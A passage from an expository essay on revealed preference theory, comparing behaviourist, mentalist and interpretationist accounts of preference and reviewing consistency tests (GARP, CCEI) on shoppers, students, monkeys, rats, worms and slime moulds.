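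Economists also rely on preferences that no choice could reveal. Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that this is why standard economics uses evidence other than choices. Hausman gives two examples. A voter chooses only between ballot papers, but we explain her vote by which government she wants. In a game where you move last, my first move depends on how I rank outcomes that only you can choose between. A behaviourist can answer that I prefer whichever outcome I would choose if it were up to me, but she is then relying on hypothetical choices as well as actual ones.

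### Letting beliefs in

Romeo's choice was misleading because he was wrong about Juliet, and critics of revealed preference theory often use such cases against it. Beck repeats an example from Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts the point about beliefs but keeps a behavioural reading of preference. Thoma argues that economists need only a "limited mentalism" about the options. The description of an option should match what the chooser believes about it, and should include any feature he perceives that would change his choice if he believed it were absent. Sam's choice is therefore described as choosing avocado cream, and the polite guest's as turning down "the last mango". Saying that the guest prefers an apple to the last mango still means only that he does or would choose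 the apple, so we don't have to know whether manners or generosity held him back.

Beck doubts that this avoids motives, because the obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that he cares about it. Thoma therefore seems to need the same information as a mentalist, only under a different name. This objection is only partly right. A host could tell the guest that there are more mangoes in the kitchen and see whether he now takes one. If he does, she has learned that it matters to him whether a mango is the last one, but not why.

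The larger problem is that Thoma's rule uses every feature that affects a choice to distinguish options, however silly the feature. If Broome's traveller cares whether a brochure is stapled or glued, the rule counts that difference as creating a new option, and his preferences are no longer circular. That is acceptable in a theory meant only to describe and predict choices, but it means the theory provides no basis for criticising him.

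Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice isn't a choice. Saying that Sam would take avocado cream if he believed it was on offer attributes a disposition to him. Because that disposition depends on a belief, Hausman counts it as a mental state. The philosopher Francesco Guala agrees that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, but he thinks many different causes can produce them. He concludes that preferences are not patterns of behaviour and need not be mental states, so a committee or a robot could have them. Hausman grants this and limits his own account to human preferences, so he and Guala disagree about rather little.

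### Preferences as causes

Hausman uses "preference" in a broad sense to mean a total comparative evaluation, one that covers everything that influences a choice apart from beliefs and constraints. The evaluation doesn't have to be careful and may rest on a whim. It also doesn't have to concern the person's own welfare, since someone can prefer that her party win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect her.

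In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) argues that mentalism fits many ordinary choices badly. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting. But on the quiet day she thought only that she likes coffee, and never formed an attitude to either of these more specific options.

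Hausman answers that a record of choices is no more specific. An economist who has watched this woman for months will still be surprised when a sore throat leads her to drink tea. No one has a complete ranking that covers every circumstance. He regards such rankings as an idealisation that works well enough when, say, someone compares a few cars over a short period.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism by comparing preferences with electrons. Physicists can't see electrons, but they accept that electrons exist because their best theories of what they do see need them. Psychologists took a similar step when they gave up behaviourism. Children learning to speak never make certain mistakes that we would expect if they merely responded to what they heard, which is hard to explain unless they have some capacity for language. Dietrich and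 List think economists can justify treating preferences and beliefs as real in the same way. They distinguish mental states from the brain processes that underlie them, so they don't conclude that economists should study brains.

Beck connects this with functionalism, the view that a mental state's kind depends on its causal role, not on what it is made of. A functionalist can say that a preference produced a choice and leave it to psychologists to explain how the preference works. Beck returns to the coffee drinker to show what such a claim adds. If we see her only on quiet days, a utility function that always assigns coffee more utility than tea perfectly summarizes the choices we see. But it is false as a claim about what produces them, because whatever makes her choose coffee on those days would make her choose tea before a meeting.

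This counts against anyone who thinks that a preference is a pattern in the choices a person has actually made. It has less force against Thoma, who also includes the choices a person would make, because this woman would choose tea. The comparison with electrons is also limited, because physicists can detect electrons in many independent ways, whereas a preference posited to explain one shopper's receipts may predict only more of the same receipts. The preference becomes a serious hypothesis when it also predicts what she will say, or what she will pay to avoid a substitute.

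### Using the theory as advice

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes some economists as holding that a rational choice is only a consistent one, and that a consistent choice is only one that fits some theory. On this view, anyone whose choices a theory predicts is rational, so the theory can't give her a reason to choose differently. This matters because people also want to use utility theory to decide what to do.

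*Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of José Luis Bermúdez's book of that name, sets out an argument that the behaviourist reading gives too little guidance. It can tell someone to make her choices consistent with one another, but it "cannot restrict choice in novel situations". Suppose a nurse is offered a job abroad and has never faced a similar choice. If whatever she picks counts as what she prefers, she can't disobey the advice to pick what she prefers. But if her preference is a state of mind, her choice can fail to match it, so she has a reason to think before choosing.

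Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing how people choose, but argues that we need the behaviourist one to say how they should choose.

The usual defence of maximizing expected utility suggests why a preference may have to be more than a pattern in choices. Suppose Leo's desire for a week in Rome has a strength of 10, his desire for a week in Wales has a strength of 5, and staying at home counts as 0. If these numbers are his utilities, the theory requires him to be indifferent between Wales and a coin toss between Rome and staying at home. If Leo is cautious, he could ask why he should be indifferent. The standard answer is a theorem that if his choices among gambles satisfy certain conditions, he chooses as if he were maximizing the expectation of some set of numbers. But the theorist works those numbers out from Leo's choices.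 If he takes Wales over the coin toss, the theorist gives Wales more than half of Rome's number, however strong Leo's desires are.

So the theorem supports the rule on the behaviourist reading, where the rule requires only that Leo be consistent. On the mentalist reading, the rule requires more than consistency and needs another argument. Sen would find the behaviourist's rule too weak. Osmani quotes Sen's definition of rationality as subjecting one's choices, including one's objectives and values, to "reasoned scrutiny". Leo could satisfy every condition on gambles without ever asking whether he has good reasons to go to Rome.

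### Making sense of a whole person

A third group of philosophers, the interpretationists, thinks that preferences are real but doesn't look for them behind behaviour. On their view, having a preference consists in behaving in ways that, taken as a whole, make most sense if we attribute that preference to you. Donald Davidson called the attempt to work out someone's beliefs and desires from her actions "radical interpretation", and held that it is possible only if we assume that these attitudes fit together in a roughly rational way. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, recounts how David Lewis showed that expected utility theory captures Davidson's assumptions, and how Davidson later extended the method to what a person means by her sentences. Daniel Dennett held a related view, on which someone has a desire if we can reliably predict what she does by treating her as a rational agent who has it.

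A behaviourist identifies a preference from a particular set of choices. An interpretationist assigns preferences, beliefs and meanings together, and they have to fit everything the person does, including what she says and regrets. On this second view, a single set of choices can mislead. In Sen's story, the first boy complains that his friend took the large apple. A behaviourist who studies only choices between apples has to ignore the complaint, but a good interpretationist account of the boy must explain it.

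Interpretationists can agree with Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer needs assumptions she can't learn by watching Tom, but they treat these assumptions as part of what "wanting" means.

This answer is less convincing when two sensible interpretations fit equally well. Interpretationists have argued that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out from those alone what a person believes and wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reject that argument in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. If everything Tom ever does fits both a fondness for biscuits and a failing struggle to give them up, an interpretationist has to say that neither account is the true one, even though Tom might think one of them is.

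### Ten years of the same toothpaste

Marta has bought Brand A toothpaste every month for ten years. It was her parents' brand, and she reaches for the red tube without looking at the others. Her choices are consistent and easy to predict. The views differ on what she prefers, what she will do if the maker withdraws Brand A, and whether her choices are evidence about her welfare.

| View | What she prefers | If Brand A disappears | Her welfare |
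|---|---|---|---|
| Gul and Pesendorfer, Binmore | Brand A | No prediction without other choices or an assumption about what she looks for | She is better off with A only if "better off" means "gets what she chooses" |
| Thoma | Brand A, described as she sees it | She prefers whichever brand she would take, which we have yet to find out | No conclusion |
| Hausman | Brand A, if some ranking guides her, however careless | Depends on what she wants from toothpaste and believes about the other brands | No conclusion unless she is well informed and choosing for her own good |
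| Dietrich and List | Whatever the best theory of her shopping posits, which may be a habit and no preference | Whatever that theory predicts | No conclusion without a further premise |
| Interpretationism | Perhaps only not having to think about toothpaste | Perhaps another red tube | Some evidence that she values the saved effort, none about her teeth |

The disappearance of Brand A is a fair test for behaviourists because it requires only a prediction. Suppose Brand A has always been the cheapest. An economist who fits a utility function to Marta's purchases may conclude that she cares about price and predict that she will switch to the next cheapest brand, which comes in a blue tube. If Marta looks for a red tube instead, the prediction fails. The economist could have suspected this from her past choices if Brand A had ever become more expensive and she had kept buying it. If prices never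 changed, the quickest way to find out what she cares about is to ask her. Gul and Pesendorfer would let the economist use Marta's answer as an idea for a new model but not as evidence for it, and here that restriction makes the economist worse at predicting choices.

Habit is awkward for mentalists too, as we would expect from Thoma's argument about unreflective choice. Marta may have compared brands once and then stopped thinking about it, or she may never have compared them. We could tell her that Brand A now contains something she is allergic to. If she stops buying it, her habit responds to her beliefs as Guala's dispositions do, and it seems reasonable to call it a preference. If she keeps reaching for it even though she believes the warning and dreads the rash, only a strict behaviourist would say that she prefers Brand A.

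### Where this leaves Sen's objections

Gul and Pesendorfer don't have to answer Sen's argument that choices can't be inconsistent by themselves, because they can treat alpha as a prediction without calling anyone who violates it inconsistent. Sen also objects that one ranking can't represent a person's interests, duties and choices. They avoid this objection if they say that the ranking represents only her choices, but not if they also call it her welfare. The silent prisoners are a problem for them even if they only want to predict choices, because how a prisoner responds to the governor's offer depends on why he stayed silent.

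Thoma treats a chooser's options as depending on what the chooser believes, so she can describe both the polite guest and Romeo without contradiction. Buridan's ass is harder for her, because on her account it prefers whichever haystack it would eat from.

Hausman agrees with Sen that we need to look beyond choices, and he separates preference from welfare, but his account does not allow for choice against one's preferences. Dietrich and List can posit norms and commitments alongside preferences, which lets them accommodate nearly all of Sen's cases. But they need evidence other than the choices themselves to decide which of these to posit.

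Interpretationists can use such evidence, and the more they know about a prisoner's life, the better they can tell whether loyalty or affection kept him silent. Their view faces a difficulty when everything in the prisoner's life fits both motives. Sen assumed that one or the other kept him silent, but an interpretationist has to deny that there is anything more to find out.

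## How much does passing a consistency test show?

Economists can check whether a record of purchases fits a stable ranking without first settling what a preference is. They have run these tests on shoppers and students, and more recently on monkeys and language models. Most people do fairly well. What that shows depends on how hard the test was to pass and how many different aims would have led to the same result.

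### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

Afriat's theorem guarantees that purchases satisfying GARP fit some continuous and increasing utility function, where "increasing" means that more is better. Some condition like this is needed because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases.

Suppose Hana has £20 a week for fruit. When apples cost £1 and pears £2, she buys ten apples and five pears. The next week the prices swap, and she buys five apples and ten pears. Each basket would have cost £25 in the other week, so her choices don't conflict.

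To construct a utility function for her, we can use an intermediate step that Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out as part of a proposal for testing language models. We look for a utility number u for each basket and a positive number λ for each week, which represents how much an extra pound was worth to her then. For any two weeks s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − what she spent in week t)

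In other words, if basket s was better than the one she bought in week t, it must have been expensive enough to explain why she didn't buy it. Such numbers exist whenever the purchases satisfy GARP. For Hana, we can give both baskets the same utility and set λ to 1 in both weeks, since 0 is less than 5. The utility of any basket is then its cost at the first week's prices or at the second week's, whichever is lower. Her own baskets have a utility of 20, and nothing else she could have bought has a higher utility.

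A function that multiplies the number of apples by the number of pears fits her purchases just as well. But if pears rise to £5 and apples cost £1, this function is highest at ten apples and two pears, while the first is highest at twenty apples and no pears. More purchases would narrow the range of functions that fit. The two weeks we have can't narrow it further because, as Andrews emphasises, once purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data could show that the buyer isn't maximizing a utility function.

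### How bad is a violation?

The shopper who broke WARP also violates GARP. She bought two apples and four pears one week, and four apples and two pears the next. She spent £10 each week, when the other week's basket would have cost £8.

Economists usually grade such violations with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. We choose a share e between 0 and 1, and count a basket as passed over only if it would have cost no more than that share of what the buyer spent. At e = 0.9 we ignore baskets that would have cost more than £9, but the £8 baskets still count, so the violation remains. At e = 0.8 the reduced budget is £8, exactly what each of those baskets would have cost, and GARP allows ties, so the violation disappears. Her CCEI is 0.8, the largest share that removes the violation.

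Many economists would say that she wasted 20 per cent of her income. That seems right here, because she would have spent £16 instead of £20 if she had bought each basket in the other week. *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) shows that this reading doesn't work in general. In Echenique's example, scaled to a budget of £10, one basket would have cost £5 in the other week and the other £8. Swapping them would save £7 out of £20, or 35 per cent, yet the CCEI is again 0.8, because the cycle disappears as soon as we stop counting the £8 basket. He also argues that we can't say that the buyer could have reached the same utility with less money, because no utility function fits what she did.

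*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index as a measure of approximate cost efficiency. On this reading, a score of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, the buyer could never have done better while spending 20 per cent less. Echenique recommends similar wording, so the disagreement is more about how useful the index is than about its definition.

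His other objection, that the CCEI ignores how often conflicts occur, is harder to answer. Alice buys according to one taste in nine periods out of ten and a very different taste in the tenth, while Bob alternates between the same two tastes. Alice seems much more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8 because the index depends only on how costly the worst conflict is. The Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that together satisfy GARP, would give Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.5.

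### Would a random chooser have passed?

Suppose we see what someone chooses from every menu of two or more options that can be formed from a set of three. Only six of the 24 possible patterns of choice fit a ranking of the options, so someone who chooses at random passes one time in four. With four options, 24 of the 20,736 patterns fit, so she passes one time in 864. With five, she passes about once in 2.6 billion. But if there are three options and we see only her choices from the three pairs, she passes three times in four.

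When people choose from budgets, the difficulty of the test depends on where the budgets cross. Hana could have violated GARP only by buying, in each week, a basket that she could also have afforded in the other week. Such baskets make up a third of each budget line. Someone who picked a random point on each line would therefore violate GARP one time in nine, so Hana's passing is almost no evidence that she has a stable ranking.

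Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that economists simulate buyers who pick points at random on any given set of budgets. The share who violate GARP is the power of the test. Andreoni and Miller compare several earlier experiments this way in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). One by James Cox, with three goods and seven budgets, supported utility maximization, but its power was only 0.49, so about half of random buyers would have passed too. Aurelio Mattei's experiment, with eight goods and twenty budgets, had a power of 0.99, and between 30 and 50 per cent of his subjects violated GARP.

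Scoring higher than random choices may still be too easy a test. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China. The customers made 22 choices about risky investments, and the researchers also had records of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, and random choices rarely scored above 0.9 in either setting.

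Chen and colleagues then used a stricter comparison. They kept each person's budgets but shuffled the shares she had spent on the two goods, so January's shares might be paired with June's prices. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people scored clearly higher on their real choices than on their shuffled ones, but in the supermarket only 23 per cent did. The average scores in the two settings were almost identical, but the experimental score was much better evidence that people were maximizing something.

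The other customers didn't necessarily fill their baskets at random. Someone who spends about 60 per cent of her budget on meat every month will score high whether or not we shuffle the months, because constant budget shares fit a simple utility function. We can't tell from her score whether she weighs meat against vegetables or just keeps to a habit.

### Orderly averages from disorderly buyers

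The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that even the most familiar regularity in economics, that people buy less of something when its price rises, doesn't require rational buyers. Suppose a thousand shoppers each have £20 to spend on apples and pears, and each picks a random point on their budget line. On average they spend £10 on apples, so they buy ten apples when the price is £1 but only five when it is £2, though no one has decided to buy fewer because of the price. The average would still fall, to seven and a half apples, if each shopper's income rose to £30, enough to afford the old average basket with apples and pears both at £2.

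Habit can have the same effect. Suppose each shopper has £20 and tries to buy the same number of apples as last week. If the price rises to £2, anyone who used to buy more than ten has to cut down. Everyone else can buy as many as before, so the average falls.

When apples cost £1 and pears £2, the random shoppers buy ten apples and five pears on average, and when the prices swap, they buy five apples and ten pears. These averages match Hana's baskets. An economist who saw only the averages could conclude that a typical shopper maximizes the product of apples and pears, although none of them maximizes anything. Testing the shoppers individually over many weeks, with budgets that cross, would show that nearly all of them choose inconsistently. So Becker's argument weakens the evidence from market demand more than the evidence from individual choices.

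### Selfish, fair and generous

Andreoni and Miller tested whether individuals who give money away do so consistently. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. Most students made eight decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. The number of points a token was worth to the student and to the partner depended on the decision, and each point was worth ten cents. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

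The tests were reasonably demanding. Of 50,000 simulated students who chose at random, 78 per cent violated GARP on the eight budgets and 95 per cent on the eleven. Only 18 of the real students violated any of the revealed preference axioms, and only three had a CCEI below 0.95.

But the students wanted very different things. Forty kept every token, 25 always gave both people the same number of points, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them. The other hundred fell somewhere between these patterns. For example, with 60 tokens the three exact types would divide the points as follows:

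| Pattern | Token worth 1 point if kept, 2 if passed | Token worth 2 points if kept, 1 if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 60 for self, 0 for partner | 120 for self, 0 for partner |
| Equal points | 40 each | 40 each |
| Largest total | 0 for self, 120 for partner | 120 for self, 0 for partner |

Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism can be rational, by which they mean that a utility function can represent it. Their results support this, but they also show that a high score reveals little about someone's aims, since a student could follow any of the three patterns without violating GARP. Knowing the pattern doesn't establish the motive either, since a student who always divides the points equally may care about her partner or may be following a rule of fairness, much like Sen's silent prisoners.

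A different kind of choice revealed a motive that the original budgets couldn't. The 34 students in the last session also faced five fixed divisions of tokens between themselves and a partner, and chose how much every token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. Any value below ten cents cost both people money. Eight students chose a lower value at least once, mostly when the partner was due to receive more than they were. They were apparently willing to pay to avoid falling so far behind.

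Andreoni and Miller also used their estimated utility functions to predict what people would do in other experiments. For an earlier study in which people played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with changing partners, they predicted that 6 to 22 per cent of choices would be cooperative, and the actual figure was 20 per cent. The range is wide, but a correct prediction about a new situation supports a utility function in a way that passing GARP doesn't.

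### Is consistency a skill?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, use consistency to measure how well people make decisions. They had 1,182 Dutch adults divide points between two accounts 25 times, at varying exchange rates. Each account had an equal chance of being the only one to pay out. In the 2013 working paper, Choi and colleagues report an average CCEI of 0.881. Men, younger people, and people with more income and education scored higher on average.

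They then compared the scores with household wealth. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. The main estimate came from 517 households, and adjusting for income in earlier years made little difference. The result suggests that the scores measure something that matters outside the laboratory, but greater wealth may also lead to higher scores, because people with more money to manage may get more practice at this kind of decision.

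A perfect score doesn't guarantee a good decision. Someone who puts every point into the same account satisfies GARP and has a CCEI of 1. But whenever points in that account cost more, she could have had more points at the same odds by choosing the other account. Choi and colleagues reasonably call this an error. To detect it, they added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, which lowered the average score to 0.733.

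This stricter test assumes that people want points and don't care which account they come from. That assumption is plausible here, but it is an external reference in Sen's sense, since it doesn't come from the choices themselves.

If consistency were a general skill, people who are consistent in one setting would tend to be consistent in another. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the customers' consistency scores in the experiment and in the supermarket. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made decisions about risk, about sharing with a partner, and about buying ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their consistency scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

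Participants' use of the same rules of thumb in both tasks may explain part of even this modest agreement. In the risk task, about a quarter of the participants kept to options near the middle when prices were similar. Of these, 45 per cent did the same in the sharing task, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

The result makes it risky to call someone a consistent person based on one kind of task. It doesn't refute the link with wealth, because Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct the supermarket budgets from purchase records, and errors in those budgets could hide a real correlation.

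### Reasons for failing

A low score is no easier to interpret. Choi and colleagues note that people may violate consistency because they slip with the mouse, miscalculate, or simplify a hard problem in a way that leads to conflicting choices. People may also have stable preferences that depend on something the observer hasn't recorded.

The supermarket data contain a likely example of this last cause. Chen and colleagues found that customers shifted their spending from meat towards vegetables in spring. The average CCEI was 0.995 for spring purchases and 0.996 for autumn. Combining the two seasons lowered the average by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when the researchers divided the same purchases at random instead of by season. The difference is small, but it suggests that some of the apparent inconsistency came from customers wanting different food at different times of year.

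Violations can also come from learning. In the risk experiment, the average score rose from 0.967 in the first eleven decisions to 0.981 in the last eleven, and different preferences fitted the two halves. Someone who works out halfway through how much risk she is willing to take may then contradict her earlier choices. She could score lower over the whole experiment than someone who never thought about risk and divided the tokens equally every time.

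## What does consistent choice in animals and simple organisms show?

A consistency test needs only a record of choices, so researchers can give one to an animal that can't say what it wants. Rats, monkeys and a microscopic worm have passed tests like those economists give to students and shoppers. Bees, birds and a brainless slime mould have failed other kinds of consistency test. The worm has also failed one of these other kinds, so we can't use these results to divide species into those with stable preferences and those without.

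### Two streams of food

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested whether its feeding satisfies GARP, the condition that rules out cycles in a buyer's purchases. They used suction to hold each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid, so that its head could swing between them. One stream carried bacteria on which worms grow fast, and the other bacteria on which they grow more slowly.

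A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, which takes effort. Katzen and colleagues counted these contractions, or pumps, from their electrical signals and treated each one as a unit of money. Doubling the density of bacteria in a stream doubles the food a worm gets per pump, which halves the price. The worm can't pump in both streams at once, so a pump spent on one food can't be spent on the other. Some worms pumped much more than others, so the researchers measured spending as a share of each worm's total, which gives every worm the same budget.

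Suppose the better food has a density of 1 and the poorer food a density of 3, and the densities are then swapped. A worm that makes half its pumps in each stream gets 0.5 units of the better food and 1.5 of the poorer one before the swap, and 1.5 and 0.5 after it. Each time, the worm didn't have enough pumps to get the other meal, so the two choices don't conflict. To violate GARP, it would have to make at least three-quarters of its pumps in the less dense stream both times.

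The experiment used seven combinations of densities and 203 worms. Some of the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, which Katzen and colleagues call training. The researchers averaged the worms' choices at each combination and found no violations among the seven averages for trained worms or the seven for untrained ones. They also simulated 100 million data sets with the same averages and sampling error, and none contained a violation.

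But the test was easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculate that worms feeding at random would have passed it 87 per cent of the time. Random feeders would pass a widely used test with 11 budgets only 6 per cent of the time, but the researchers didn't run that test on worms. Instead, they fitted a curve to the seven averages and used it to predict that real worms would pass with a probability of at least 98 per cent. Each worm also fed from only one combination of densities, for 12 minutes, so the experiment couldn't test whether individual worms choose consistently. Becker's random shoppers showed that average choices can be orderly even when individual choices aren't.

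### A rule that cannot fail

The prediction about 11 budgets adds little evidence because it follows from the shape of the curve. The worms used a larger share of their pumps on the better food when it was denser relative to the poorer food. Katzen and colleagues prove that any feeder with this pattern satisfies GARP. In the example above, a worm could violate GARP only by eating at least 0.75 units of the better food before the swap and at most 0.75 after it. But the swap makes that food three times as dense, so a worm that uses at least the same share of its pumps on it will eat at least three times as much.

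A worm that always made half its feeding pumps in each stream, whatever the streams contained, would also satisfy GARP. At equal densities, the real worms made most of their pumps in the better food, and training strengthened this preference. When the better food was sparse enough, they made most of their pumps in the poorer one. These changes are more informative than the lack of GARP violations, because they show that food quality, food density and experience all affect what a worm eats.

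The mechanism seems simple. Worms pumped at about the same rate in both foods, so what they ate depended on where their heads were. They bent their heads farther into the stream they preferred. A worm could do this by reacting to the change in taste or smell as its head crosses the border, without comparing two whole meals. Katzen and colleagues accept that satisfying GARP doesn't require or establish reasoning. They also write that an organism that maximizes utility must be maximizing subjective value, since "it is reasonable to maximize only what is valued". This claim is unobjectionable if "valued" just means "favoured in choice", but the experiment doesn't show that the worm feels a want.

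The worms usually ate some of both foods, so it is also hard to say what they maximize. If they maximized the amount of the better food, they would feed only from that stream, and if they maximized total food, they would feed only from the denser one. Maximizing growth predicts nearly the same behavior as maximizing total food, because worms grow only slightly faster on the better food (0.50 per day against 0.43), too little to make up for the differences in density. The worms may benefit from variety or from checking whether something better has turned up on the other side, or they may be unable to stop swinging their heads. A utility function that economists often use for human consumers fits the worms' choices well, but it would fit equally well whichever of these explanations is right.

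Katzen and colleagues also looked for utility in the worm's nervous system. They recorded from AWC, a sensory neuron from one of the 12 pairs that respond to food. It reacted strongly when the food changed from better to poorer, and training made this reaction stronger. Activating AWC is known to cut head bends short, so the reaction could help turn the head back towards the better food. Worms with a mutation that impairs AWC and one other pair still preferred the better food, but training had no detectable effect on this preference.

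However, AWC's activity across the seven combinations didn't correlate with the utility of what the worms ate, or with any other measure of value the researchers tried. It was strongest when the two foods were about equally dense, so that density couldn't help a worm find the better stream. AWC may therefore help worms choose consistently without representing the utility that their choices appear to maximize. The other food-sensing neurons might represent that utility together, or worms might choose consistently without any signal that represents it.

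### Rats, capuchins and macaques

Experiments with larger animals can test one individual many times. In the 1970s the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues gave rats a limited number of lever presses. One lever delivered root beer and the other Collins mix, a lemon-flavoured cocktail mixer. The researchers changed how much each press delivered, and adjusted the number of presses so that a rat could still get its old combination of drinks.

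Suppose a rat has 300 presses, each cup of either drink takes one press, and the rat chooses 150 cups of each. Root beer then goes up to two presses, and the rat gets 450 presses, just enough for the same 150 cups of each. If it now chooses more root beer than before, it breaks WARP, because its new combination would have required fewer than 300 presses at the old prices. The rats shifted towards whichever drink had become cheaper, as the theory requires. They were less responsive to the prices of necessities. Katzen and colleagues note that rats' demand for food pellets and water is inelastic, meaning consumption falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

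Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to buy food with tokens. The monkeys bought more of a food when it became cheaper, and standard price theory described their purchases well. The researchers then let them choose between two sellers. One showed a monkey one piece of apple and half the time added a second. The other showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both sellers gave one or two pieces with equal probability, but the monkeys preferred the one who sometimes added a piece. So the monkeys responded sensibly to prices, but their choices also depended on how a seller presented the food.

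In *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, seven capuchins chose between two brands that initially cost the same, and none had a significant preference. When one brand became cheaper, six chose it at least 94 per cent of the time, and the seventh chose it 70 per cent. The researchers also tested whether learning the prices changed how much the monkeys liked each brand, as it often does in people, who may enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive. The four monkeys that finished the tests showed no such effect.

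The most detailed results come from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Cambridge, where macaques choose between bundles of two drinks. Two rectangles on a screen show how much of each drink is in each bundle. The researchers vary one amount until the monkey chooses each bundle half the time, then count the two bundles as equally good. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, give an example in which a monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice and a bundle with 0.3 ml each of blackcurrant and grape. It therefore gave up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. They found 545 such points of indifference and used them to draw 30 indifference curves, each joining bundles that the monkey liked equally.

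An earlier paper had tested whether curves like these could predict new choices as well as summarise the data. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) report that the curves predicted choices that hadn't been used to draw them, that the monkeys' preferences were transitive, and that their choices satisfied WARP when the number of options changed. A poster from the Higher School of Economics (2020) summarises the WARP test, which produced 33 new points for four pairs of liquids. The points were on average 0.04 ml from the existing curves, and all fell within the curves' 95 per cent intervals.

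Macaques choose less consistently when risk is involved. Under expected utility theory, a monkey that prefers a certain 0.25 ml of juice to an 80 per cent chance of 0.5 ml should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of 0.25 ml to a 20 per cent chance of 0.5 ml. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave three macaques thousands of such choices. The monkeys rarely reversed their preferences outright, but they often chose the smaller amount much more or less frequently in the second pair than in the first. A model in which monkeys give some probabilities too much weight and others too little fitted their choices better than expected utility did. People make similar choices in Allais's problem. A macaque can therefore rank juices consistently even if its choices among gambles do not meet the conditions for measuring how much it values each juice.

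### Decoys

Animals seldom choose the same option every time, so researchers compare how often they choose each one. They commonly test two conditions. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, requires that adding a third option not change the ratio of x choices to y choices. Regularity, the counterpart of Property alpha for choice frequencies, requires that no existing option be chosen more often when another is added.

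A decoy is a third option that animals seldom choose but that changes their choice between the other two, x and y. Typically the decoy is clearly worse than x but not clearly worse than y, and adding it makes x more popular. Sharoni Shafir, Tom Waite and Brian Smith reported such effects in honeybees and gray jays in 2002. The bees chose among artificial flowers, and the jays had to reach farther into tubes to get more raisins. Melissa Bateson and colleagues found similar effects in hummingbirds choosing among artificial flowers that differed in the amount and sweetness of their nectar. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* also lists dogs among the animals affected by decoys, and cites evidence that even an option honeybees can't have, such as an empty feeder, can affect their choices.

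Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, asked whether such effects depend on having a brain. They tested the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that can spread into a large mat and grows towards food. The options differed in their amount of food and their exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. Discover reports that the slime moulds split evenly between two options, but about 80 to 20 after the researchers added a poorer third one. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* concludes that slime moulds compare the available foods instead of giving each a fixed value. That fits the results, which suggest that decoy effects don't require anything like human thought.

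The effects aren't universal. Bateson (2002) offered starlings three food sources that differed in how much the number of pellets varied. The birds' choices satisfied transitivity and regularity, but they favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when all three were available. Hemingway (2021) also lists decoy effects in frogs and fish, but says the conditions that produce them are still poorly understood.

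Researchers have traced some inconsistent choices in *C. elegans* to particular neurons. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms at a time in a dish with two attractive smells or tastes. In over 85 per cent of the 378 pairs tested, the worms preferred the option that attracted more worms when offered alone. But among three of the smells, their preferences were circular. They preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

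A group can produce a cycle like this even if every member has a consistent ranking, just as majority votes can. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most now chose diacetyl, so the cycle didn't come from a permanent minority with a different ranking. It seems to arise because diacetyl changes how worms react to trimethylthiazole. When diacetyl filled the dish, worms moved away from trimethylthiazole instead of towards it, but those without a particular diacetyl receptor still approached it. Filling the dish with trimethylthiazole didn't put worms off diacetyl.

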